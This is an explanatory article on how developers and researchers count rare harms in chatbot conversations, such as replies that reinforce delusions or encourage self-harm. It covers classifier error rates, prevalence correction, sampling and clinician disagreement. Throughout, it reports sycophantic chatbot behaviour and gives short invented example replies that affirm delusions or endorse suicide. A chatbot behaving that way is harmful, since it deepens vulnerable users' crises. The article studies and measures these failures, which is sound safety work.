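# Detecting rare serious harms in private chatbot conversations

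## What counts as a serious harm in a private conversation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude converse in ordinary language, using a large language model to generate each reply from the conversation so far. People use them for homework, code and recipes, and also for company, advice and confession. In a very small share of these conversations, the replies may feed a delusion or encourage someone to hurt themselves. The press has reported such conversations since at least 2023, when the Brussels Times wrote about a Belgian man who died by suicide after exchanges with a chatbot. Lawsuits and psychiatrists' case descriptions came later.

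Developers and outside researchers are trying to find out how often serious harms occur in private chatbot conversations. These harms are rare events among more than a billion users, and usually only the user and the company can read the conversations. The counts also depend heavily on what developers and researchers accept as a case.

### Two kinds of harmful reply

Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot affirms or elaborates on a user's fixed false belief. Suppose a man writes that songs on the radio now contain instructions for him, and that his sister thinks he is ill. The chatbot replies that his sister may not be ready to hear what he hears, and offers to help him decode tonight's playlist.

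The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Delusions may be persecutory (someone is plotting against me), grandiose (I have a unique gift or mission) or erotomanic (a particular person is secretly in love with me). Psychosis is a broader condition, which *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review, describes as a clinically significant distortion of reality, mainly involving delusions or hallucinations. A hallucination here means a sensory experience with no external stimulus, unlike an "AI hallucination", which is a false statement in a model's output.

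Self-harm encouragement means chatbot replies that approve of, assist or urge suicide or self-injury. Suppose a woman writes that her children would be better off without her and that she has made up her mind. The chatbot encourages self-harm if it replies that it respects her decision and that she has been strong for long enough. The woman is experiencing suicidal ideation, which means thinking about, wishing for or planning one's own death by suicide. It ranges from a passing wish not to wake up to a settled plan.

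Assistance is easier to overlook than approval. According to *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025), one failure of current models is providing information that could help someone plan, even after the user's messages have given warning signs. Such a reply can read as a neutral answer to a factual question, because only the earlier messages show what is wrong with it.

Carlbring and Andersson trace both failures to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with and flatter the user. Therapists balance support with gentle confrontation and do not go along with a delusion. Developers train chatbots partly to satisfy users, which makes the chatbots more likely to agree.

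### The label "AI psychosis"

Newspapers usually call the delusional cases "AI psychosis", a name clinicians dispute. In *The Parallel Consultation*, Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) use "AI-associated psychosis" to describe timing. The term covers psychotic symptoms, especially delusions, that began or worsened while the person was using a chatbot. They write that it is not an established diagnosis and that the existing case reports and media accounts cannot establish that the chatbot caused the symptoms.

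Carlbring and Andersson object that people with psychosis have long built the technology of their day into their delusions, attributing private messages to radio, then television, then online platforms. A 1919 paper cited by Moore and colleagues already described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, put more weight on a chatbot's new ability to help build the delusion through successive personalised replies. Carlbring and Andersson concede that this interactivity may alter the risk, so the two sides disagree less about the danger than about whether it deserves a new name.

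Practitioners seem to take a similar view. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports a poll of the society's members from January and February 2026. Of the 94 who answered a question about their view of "AI psychosis", 58 called the term misleading but the phenomenon concerning, 19 called it simply concerning, and 8 thought it overblown. The sample is small, and its members were already interested in the subject.

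The choice of term matters when counting cases. "Psychosis" implies a clinical assessment, which nobody can make from a transcript, and "AI-induced" asserts a cause. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. A transcript can at least contain evidence of the symptom.

### Marker, reply and outcome

Reports on chatbots and mental health often merge three separate things:

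- A **distress marker** is something in the user's messages that suggests a crisis, whatever the chatbot replied.
- A **harmful reply** is something the chatbot wrote, here either delusion reinforcement or self-harm encouragement.
- An **outcome** is what happened to the person outside the chat, such as admission to hospital, injury or death.

OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show markers of suicidal intent. A lawsuit over a death typically alleges both harmful replies and an outcome. Hospital records start with the patient's condition and may not include anything the chatbot wrote. Moore and colleagues distinguish markers from harmful replies by using separate codes for user messages and chatbot messages.

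A marker of crisis, a harmful reply and a serious outcome can each occur without the other two. Only a marker is present when someone writes "I can't do this any more" after failing an exam, the chatbot suggests a rest and a call to a friend, and the week passes without incident. Only a harmful reply is present when a teenager with no sign of crisis asks how to cope with stress and the chatbot recommends self-injury as a release. The reply is harmful even if the teenager ignores it. Only an outcome is present when a man who has used a chatbot solely for spreadsheets is hospitalized with psychosis, since his chat history contains no marker or harmful reply.

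Even when all three occur together, the direction of cause and effect may be unclear. A person whose illness is getting worse may talk to a chatbot more as a result, and the conversation will then fill with delusional material whether or not the replies did any damage. Among more than a billion users, some will fall ill or die in any given week regardless of what a chatbot wrote to them.

### Testing the definitions

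A novelist asks a chatbot for a chapter in which a character decides to die. The messages are full of words that would normally suggest a crisis, but the despair is a fictional character's. There is no distress marker, and a chatbot that writes the scene well has not encouraged anyone to self-harm. Two later developments, neither visible in the opening request, could change that verdict. The novelist might write, forty messages later, that the character is really her, or the chatbot might include workable instructions, which can assist self-harm whatever reason was given for asking.

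A chatbot that affirms a commonly held religious belief is not reinforcing a delusion. Suppose a woman writes that God answered her prayer, and the chatbot replies that it is good to hear her faith sustains her. Her belief seems to fit the DSM's short definition of a delusion, because she holds it firmly and no evidence would change it. But the manual's glossary excludes beliefs that a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith.

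Delusions are harder to tell apart from unusual beliefs when no community shares the belief. In one of the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a person discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet uniting figures from several religions. A reader of that log has to consider how firmly the person holds the beliefs, how far they govern the person's behaviour and how much distress they cause. Moore and colleagues note that delusions vary widely on all three, and a transcript gives only partial evidence of each.

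Every count of distress markers includes users in crisis whom the chatbot helps well, so a headline that presents such a count as a count of harm misreports these conversations as harmful. For example, a student writes that he has been thinking about killing himself. The chatbot asks whether he is safe, gives him the number of a crisis line and encourages him to wake his flatmate, which he does.

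Safeguards can also remove evidence of harm. Kahlon and colleagues describe an interview study in which people who used chatbots for emotional support experienced the standard safety responses as a rejection. One of them began to self-censor as a result, so that person's next crisis might leave no sign of it in the conversation.

In the last example, the chatbot confirms a persecutory belief, with no visible consequence. A man writes that his neighbours have taken over his phone and signal to one another with their porch lights. The chatbot agrees that the pattern is too regular for coincidence. He thanks it and logs off. This is delusion reinforcement only if the belief is false, and some people's phones do carry spyware. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, a study of judicial decisions, describes a continuum of fears about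 technology, from realistic worries over privacy to frank paranoia. A single message may not show where on that continuum a person is.

If the belief is false and fixed, the reply belongs in a count of harmful replies, which measures how often people receive a reply that a clinician would regard as dangerous. A critic could fairly object to including the exchange in a count of outcomes such as injuries on the grounds that nobody was hurt, although the man's silence after logging off is poor evidence that he was fine.

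### Messages, conversations, user-weeks and people

Prevalence is the share of units that have a given feature. The common units are the message, the conversation, the user-week and the person. A user-week, the unit used in OpenAI's published estimates, is one user active in one week.

The choice of unit can change a figure enormously. Take an invented user who, over four weeks, has 40 conversations with a chatbot and receives 2,000 replies. Thirty of those replies affirm a delusion; they fall in six conversations, spread over three of the weeks. The prevalence of delusion reinforcement in this person's history is then:

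| Unit | With the feature | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbot message | 30 | 2,000 | 1.5% |
| Conversation | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| User-week | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Prevalence measured in user-weeks also doesn't show how many people are affected. If 1,000 people use a chatbot for ten weeks and ten of the 10,000 user-weeks contain a distress marker, the prevalence is 0.1%. That figure could come from one person in crisis for all ten weeks or from ten people who each had one bad week. Telling these cases apart requires following the same users over time.

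Harm that builds up slowly is a problem for the smaller units. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a recurring pattern in the published cases: the user starts with practical tasks, moves on to personal questions, and then enters a loop in which agreeable replies strengthen a belief and the user returns with a stronger version of it. Augustin and colleagues propose a similar "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot mirrors the user's language, generates content tailored to that user, and validates ideas without testing them against reality. Researchers have yet to test this proposed mechanism properly.

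A man might ask a chatbot about prime numbers in the first week. In the second week it calls his idea original, in the third it tells him that specialists often miss what outsiders see, and in the fourth it helps him draft a resignation letter so that he can work on his discovery full time. A reader who saw only one of these replies would probably take it for ordinary encouragement. His belief is a delusion because it is fixed, and only his responses to doubt over those weeks show that. Reading whole conversations helps less if he started a new one every morning, because each contains only part of the pattern.

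### How many people use chatbots

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Google counts monthly users, and SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported in August that Gemini had passed 1 billion. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the same figure in late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* collected the most recent public figures for the other large chatbots.

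| Chatbot | Users | Period | Origin of the figure |
|---|---:|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | weekly, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gemini | 1 billion | monthly, August 2026 | Google |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | monthly, May 2025 | Meta |
| Claude | 245 million | monthly, May 2026 | estimate by Sensor Tower, a market research firm |
| Grok | 117 million | monthly, March 2026 | SpaceX's stock market filing |

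At ChatGPT's size, a feature present in one user-week in 100,000 would turn up in 12,000 user-weeks every week.

These totals are rough. A monthly count includes people who opened the app once. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, which probably explains its billion users, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. Outside estimates can also differ sharply from a company's own. According to The News in Data, Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. For the same number of harmful conversations, the rate per user would be more than a third higher with Sensor Tower's count than with Google's.

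A "user" is also not always one person. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The study counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop and no account, could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

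### Who can see what

The user sees the whole conversation and knows what happened afterwards, but a person with a delusion does not recognize it as one and so may see nothing to report. Relatives notice sleeplessness or strange new certainty, but may not read the chat until they have the person's phone, sometimes after a death. Users and families provide two kinds of evidence. User reports are complaints and accounts that they send to a company, a public body or a support group. Donated transcripts are chat histories that they give to researchers, as 19 users or their families did for Moore and colleagues.

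Because the company holds messages from all its users, it has a denominator that no outsider has, which is the total number of people or conversations to search for cases. It cannot see what happens to a user after the app closes. In classifier monitoring, a company runs a model that labels messages for a defined feature, such as suicidal intent. In usage analytics, a model answers set questions about many conversations, and analysts see the resulting patterns without reading the conversations.

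A clinician can examine the patient but depends on the patient to mention the chatbot. Kahlon and colleagues cite a nationally representative American survey from November 2025 of people aged 12 to 21, in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. These young people were also more likely than others to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so some of them probably did so without mentioning the chatbot. Clinicians' case reports describe one or a few patients in detail, while studies of health records search a whole hospital system's files for mentions of chatbots. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on one such study, which covered 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

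A court can order a company to produce conversations and internal documents that it would never publish, and regulators have similar powers to demand information. This evidence can show what a person wrote, how the chatbot replied and what happened afterwards, but it is available only when someone has brought a case or opened an inquiry.

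## Why rare events are hard to count

A company that wants to know how many of its users show signs of psychosis cannot have people read a billion conversations, so it runs a classifier on them and counts the flags. The count may be roughly right for a common feature, but for a rare one it can be several times too high even when the classifier is very good, because a tiny error rate across a huge number of ordinary conversations can produce more false flags than correct ones.

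### False alarms among a million user-weeks

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If this is the true rate, one million user-weeks contain 700 with these signs and 999,300 without them.

A classifier with a recall of 90% flags nine in ten of the real cases. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other conversations.

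| | Marker present | Marker absent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 630 / 1,629, or about 39%. If specificity were 99%, there would be 9,993 false flags and precision would fall to about 6%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimates.

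The general formula, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests, is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Precision depends on prevalence, so it doesn't carry over from one population to another where prevalence differs. A developer who tests the same classifier on a set of conversations, half of which show the marker, will measure a precision of 99.9%, even though most of its flags in live traffic will be wrong.

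Social media companies ran into this problem before chatbot developers did. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. In the paper's calculation, when the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detected violations false. Missed violations distort the estimate much less, so Pinterest tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives, while requiring them to catch a minimum share of violations.

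### Correcting the count

If the company knows its classifier's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags. Flags come from real cases that the classifier catches and from non-cases that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive step by step:

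true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.1629%. The numerator is 0.001629 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.000629 and the denominator is 0.899, so the result is 0.07%, which matches the true rate.

The numerator is a small difference between two small numbers, the flagged share (0.163%) and the false positive rate (0.1%), so a small error in either can change the estimate a lot. If specificity is really 99.85%, the same 1,629 flags imply a prevalence of about 0.014%, a fifth of the earlier figure. At a specificity of 99.8%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

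| Assumed specificity | Prevalence implied by the same 1,629 flags |
|---:|---:|
| 99.95% | 0.126% |
| 99.90% | 0.070% |
| 99.85% | 0.014% |
| 99.80% | −0.041% |

Few companies will know their specificity to within 0.05 percentage points. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate that measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 randomly chosen, hand-labelled items. Even with that many labels, the false positive rate could be between 0.08% and 0.12%, and the corrected prevalence between about 0.05% and 0.09%.

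A small validation study can leave a corrected estimate very uncertain. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive on a rapid HIV test, or 5.3%. After correction for the test's errors, the estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arose because specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of good data on sensitivity and specificity perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. Published margins of error can leave out the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common ways of calculating the interval treat both error rates as known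 exactly.

There is a way to avoid needing specificity at all. The company can have clinicians label a random sample of the flags and measure precision directly, and then use:

true prevalence = flagged share × precision / recall

Labelling 400 of the 1,629 flags would give precision to within about five percentage points. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, uses a version of this idea. Its correction would have been meaningless across all reports, where prevalence was near one in a thousand, so the study applied it only to reports picked out by an initial search, where real cases were common. This method leaves out cases the initial search missed, so the company still has to know its recall.

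### Missed cases and the rule of three

Recall is much harder to measure than precision. Clinicians can measure precision by reading the 1,629 flagged user-weeks, but to measure recall they also have to find out how many cases the classifier missed. In the example, the 70 missed cases are among 998,371 unflagged user-weeks, or about one in 14,000. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of these at random has roughly an even chance of finding none.

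Recall may still be imperfect even if the reviewer finds no missed cases in a sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations. By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n independent observations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no events in n observations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. For the reviewer, the upper limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which is about 300 missed cases in the unflagged pool. Recall could therefore be as low as 68%, and the true number of cases could be as high as 930 instead of 700.

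The same rule applies to anyone who looks for a harm and doesn't find it. Suppose that researchers obtain 3,000 randomly chosen user-weeks and find no self-harm encouragement. The true rate could still be 0.1%, which at ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.2 million user-weeks every week. (A zero in a usage-analytics report can also mean that the cases fell below the minimum cluster size.)

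Finding enough cases of a rare event to study it takes a very large number of conversations. If an event occurs once in a million conversations, a researcher can expect ten cases in ten million conversations, but needs nearly 16 million to be 95% sure of getting at least ten. Even then, ten cases give only a rough estimate of how often the event occurs. Ten cases in ten million conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per million.

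A company can hide a classifier's poor recall by reporting its accuracy, the share of all items it labels correctly. Wei and colleagues built a crude keyword filter for toxic comments on news sites and ran it on 1.7 million comments that people had already labeled. The filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless and it did not flag them.

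Low recall also occurs in commercial systems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that a company used to check conversations between customers and an automated agent, and found that the model caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. In one batch, the model flagged nothing. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot estimate how many failures that batch contained, because it works by adjusting the flagged share, which was zero. A flag rate near zero from a classifier with unknown recall is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

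### Sampling by classifier score

Random sampling is inefficient because most of the conversations reviewers label are about ordinary topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. A better method uses the classifier only to choose which user-weeks people review. Most classifiers produce a score, so reviewers can read a large share of the high-scoring user-weeks and a small share of the low-scoring ones. Each label is then weighted by the number of user-weeks it represents.

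Here is how clinicians might spend 10,000 labels on the same million user-weeks with 700 real cases:

| Classifier score | User-weeks | Real cases | Labelled | Cases found | Each label stands for | Estimated cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 2,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Middle | 48,000 | 72 | 4,000 | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| Low | 950,000 | 28 | 5,000 | 0 | 190 | 0 |

The estimate is 672 cases, or 0.067%. A simple random sample of 10,000 would have found about seven cases, and the standard error on the estimated total would have been roughly 265, compared with about 80 for the weighted sample. Weighting reduces the problem of missed cases but doesn't remove it. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the bottom row, where finding one more case would have added 190 to the estimate.

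Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier makes this kind of sampling less efficient but cannot bias the result, because a person decides every label. When Dobi and colleagues deliberately degraded the classifier's scores in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the margins of error grew by 27% and then 63%. In Pinterest's live system, weighting by score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. However, a language model does most of Pinterest's labelling, and its false positives can still bias the result, even though Pinterest checks a random part of its work against human judgement.

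Wei and colleagues also tried the method on comments in six Reddit communities and found that it cut the labelling needed by 15% to 42%. But personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of visible comments there, making them 20 to 100 times as common as the marker in the example.

A related technique, prediction-powered inference, starts with the rate people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the classifier's flag rate on all the data and on that sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares it with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which becomes unstable when a classifier does little better than chance. Prediction-powered inference also needs a labelled sample with enough real cases.

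### Estimating rare replies from a model

The cases so far have been messages that users wrote or received. Researchers also study how likely a given model is to write a harmful reply, and for this they can create as much data as they like by asking the model the same question repeatedly.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Testing each request once is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when millions of people use it.

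Sampling 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut similar to sampling by score. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then weighted each answer to correct for how much less likely the original model was to write it. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from several hundred prompts. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce the behaviour, look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as they add prompts, and project the curve to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result.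 *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims for precise probabilities of individual rare events rather than forecasts.

These figures depend on the prompts the researchers chose, so none of them measures prevalence in real conversations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that its estimates of one rare behaviour, extreme use of computing resources, varied substantially between sets of prompts. To learn how often people receive harmful replies, researchers need the prompts people actually write.

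In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took OpenAI's ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A second model graded these replies, and after the new model's release the researchers graded its real replies in the same way. For GPT-5.4, they found that 5.2 in every 100,000 real replies mirrored, reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, compared with a forecast of 3.1. They also found that 3.7 in 100,000 gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide, compared with a forecast of 5.5.

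These are among the few published rates of harmful replies, as opposed to distress markers, but they are based on very few cases. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations with one graded reply each, 5.2 per 100,000 is around 36 replies and 3.7 is around 26. The self-harm rate for the earlier GPT-5.2 was 5.0 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations, or only ten replies. The apparent improvement from 5.0 to 3.7 could easily be due to chance.

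The grader's specificity matters even more at these rates. A grader with 99.995% specificity would wrongly flag five of every 100,000 harmless replies, and those errors could account for nearly the whole delusion figure. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated and describe their rates as the output of a fixed procedure that may be imperfect.

They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. To be 95% confident of reaching ten, while allowing for up to ten new kinds at once, they needed a true rate of about 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases in a sample of 700,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million. The method also generates only one new reply per conversation, so it cannot show a new model building up a user's delusion over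 several weeks.

### When experts disagree about the label

All these calculations assume that someone can identify the real cases. For delusion reinforcement and self-harm encouragement, that person is usually a clinician, and clinicians often disagree.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages, using the same instructions. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.4. Agreement was lowest for suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put immediate safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context.

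Suppose two clinicians review the 1,629 flagged user-weeks, and the stricter one accepts 400 as real while the other accepts 800. At 90% recall, those counts imply prevalences of 0.044% and 0.089%. More labels would make each estimate more precise but would not bring the two closer together, and their average would match neither clinician's definition.

Agreement can be much better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbots' handling of suicide risk reached a reliability of 0.77, and adding a language model as another rater barely changed it. It probably helped that the scoring guide covered fairly concrete things, such as whether the chatbot checked that the user was having suicidal thoughts. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This is a weaker result than a reliability of 0.77, because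 two clinicians who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

All three exercises used conversations chosen because they were about mental health. In ordinary traffic, where almost everything is harmless, percentage agreement becomes almost useless, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains. If two reviewers read the same 10,000 conversations and each mark ten as harmful, with only four in common, they agree on 99.88% of the conversations but on just four of the 16 that either of them marked. *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (2022) found a similar gap in practice when three annotators looked for mood shifts in people's posts over time. All three agreed on 69% of the posts that at least one of them labelled as showing no change, compared with 19% for gradual escalations and 8% for sudden switches.

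Assessing patients directly instead of reading transcripts would only partly help. Jafari and colleagues note that in field trials of the DSM-5, where clinicians assessed people directly, agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

### Changed definitions that look like trends

A company's quarterly figures are comparable only if the definition, the classifier and the labellers stay the same. If an update lowers the classifier's specificity from 99.9% to 99.85%, flags in the million user-weeks rise from 1,629 to 2,129, an increase of 31%, even though the same 700 people are in distress. Widening the definition from explicit statements of intent to hints of it would have a similar effect.

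Wei and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in social media companies' reports. A platform may remove more hateful posts because there is more hate, because moderation is more thorough or because its policy has changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools will change. Williams and colleagues had to recompute some older test results for GPT-5 after OpenAI changed its graders.

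Rare harms are also hard to count because their real frequency fluctuates. For a typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation between weeks under the same model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. A fall in misbehaviour after a new release may therefore be only weekly variation.

Pinterest treats any sudden rise in its estimate as suspect until it has relabelled the same items and had specialists check the ones that contribute most to the estimate. When its rules change, it periodically relabels old samples under the new rules so that the whole series uses one definition. A chatbot developer could do the same if it still has the old conversations.

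## Classifier monitoring by developers

Developers run classifiers on private conversations to step in when a user seems to be in danger and to estimate how many users are in danger. One classifier can do both, but a threshold that suits intervention often distorts the estimate.

### From a written definition to an action

To define what it monitors for, OpenAI first writes long guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and which replies are desirable. Its mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as less severe signs, such as isolated delusions. OpenAI asks outside experts to review its definitions.

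Engineers then turn the definition into a question that a model can answer about a piece of text. Phang, Lampe and colleagues published the prompts they used in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). With one prompt, the model checks whether the chatbot's last message calls the user by a pet name, such as "honey". The model reads the preceding messages for context and answers yes, no or unsure.

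Other classifiers return a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. If the threshold is too high, the system misses harmful content. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

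Some developers classify messages in two stages, because a single classifier rarely has both high recall and high precision for a rare event. Slingshot AI does this for Ash, its mental health support chatbot. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company, describe the system in *Beyond Simulations*. A fast classifier flags any message that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model checks those messages to remove false alarms. If the second model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The classifiers run separately from Ash, so they can still detect a risk that Ash misses.

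Other actions are less visible to the user. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside each conversation with Claude. It can change how Claude answers by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions the model receives from the developer. Anthropic gives the example of a user who seems to be generating spam or malware. OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking its safety rules.

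Developers send the most serious flags to human reviewers. In August 2025, OpenAI was sending conversations to a small team when it detected a user planning to harm others. The team could ban the account, and OpenAI might refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

OpenAI has since extended human review to some self-harm cases. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then examine the case. If they agree that it may be serious, OpenAI tells the contact in a short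 message that self-harm came up, but shares none of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.

### Catching one user and counting many

Developers have good reason to set a low threshold for interventions, because someone may die if the classifier misses a case, while an unnecessary banner only briefly irritates the user. Most flags for a rare event can be false, so counting banners would overestimate the number of people in crisis. Human review removes false alarms but does not recover the cases the classifier missed. Trusted Contact alerts would be an even worse measure of prevalence because they cover only people who signed up.

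A developer estimating how often a harm occurs doesn't need a fast answer, so it can run a slower model over a representative sample of complete conversations days later and have clinicians check the results.

Stamatis and colleagues ran such a check on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model screened each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinical psychologists then read conversations that this model had flagged but the live classifiers had missed. They found no case of suicide risk in which the user received no crisis resources, but they did find three mentions of self-injury that had prompted none (0.015% of all conversations and 0.38% of those flagged).

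The psychologists did not read conversations that both systems had missed, so Stamatis and colleagues describe their failure rate as a lower bound. The check was also less thorough in the second 10,000 conversations, where the psychologists read a conversation only if at least three of four runs flagged it, compared with one of four in the first 10,000. Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, so the audit doesn't show whether Ash also wrote something harmful in it.

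Ash did much worse on published safety tests than in these real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on fixed tests and more on continuous checks of real use. However, they tested Ash without the separate classifiers that protect its users, so some of the gap may come from the missing classifiers rather than from the difference between test questions and real ones.

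### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI's investigations team had been looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of conversation and results for an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. "Emotional reliance" here means signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

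| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

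The first two rows measure distress markers, so they don't show how often ChatGPT reinforced a delusion or encouraged self-harm. The other four rows measure replies.

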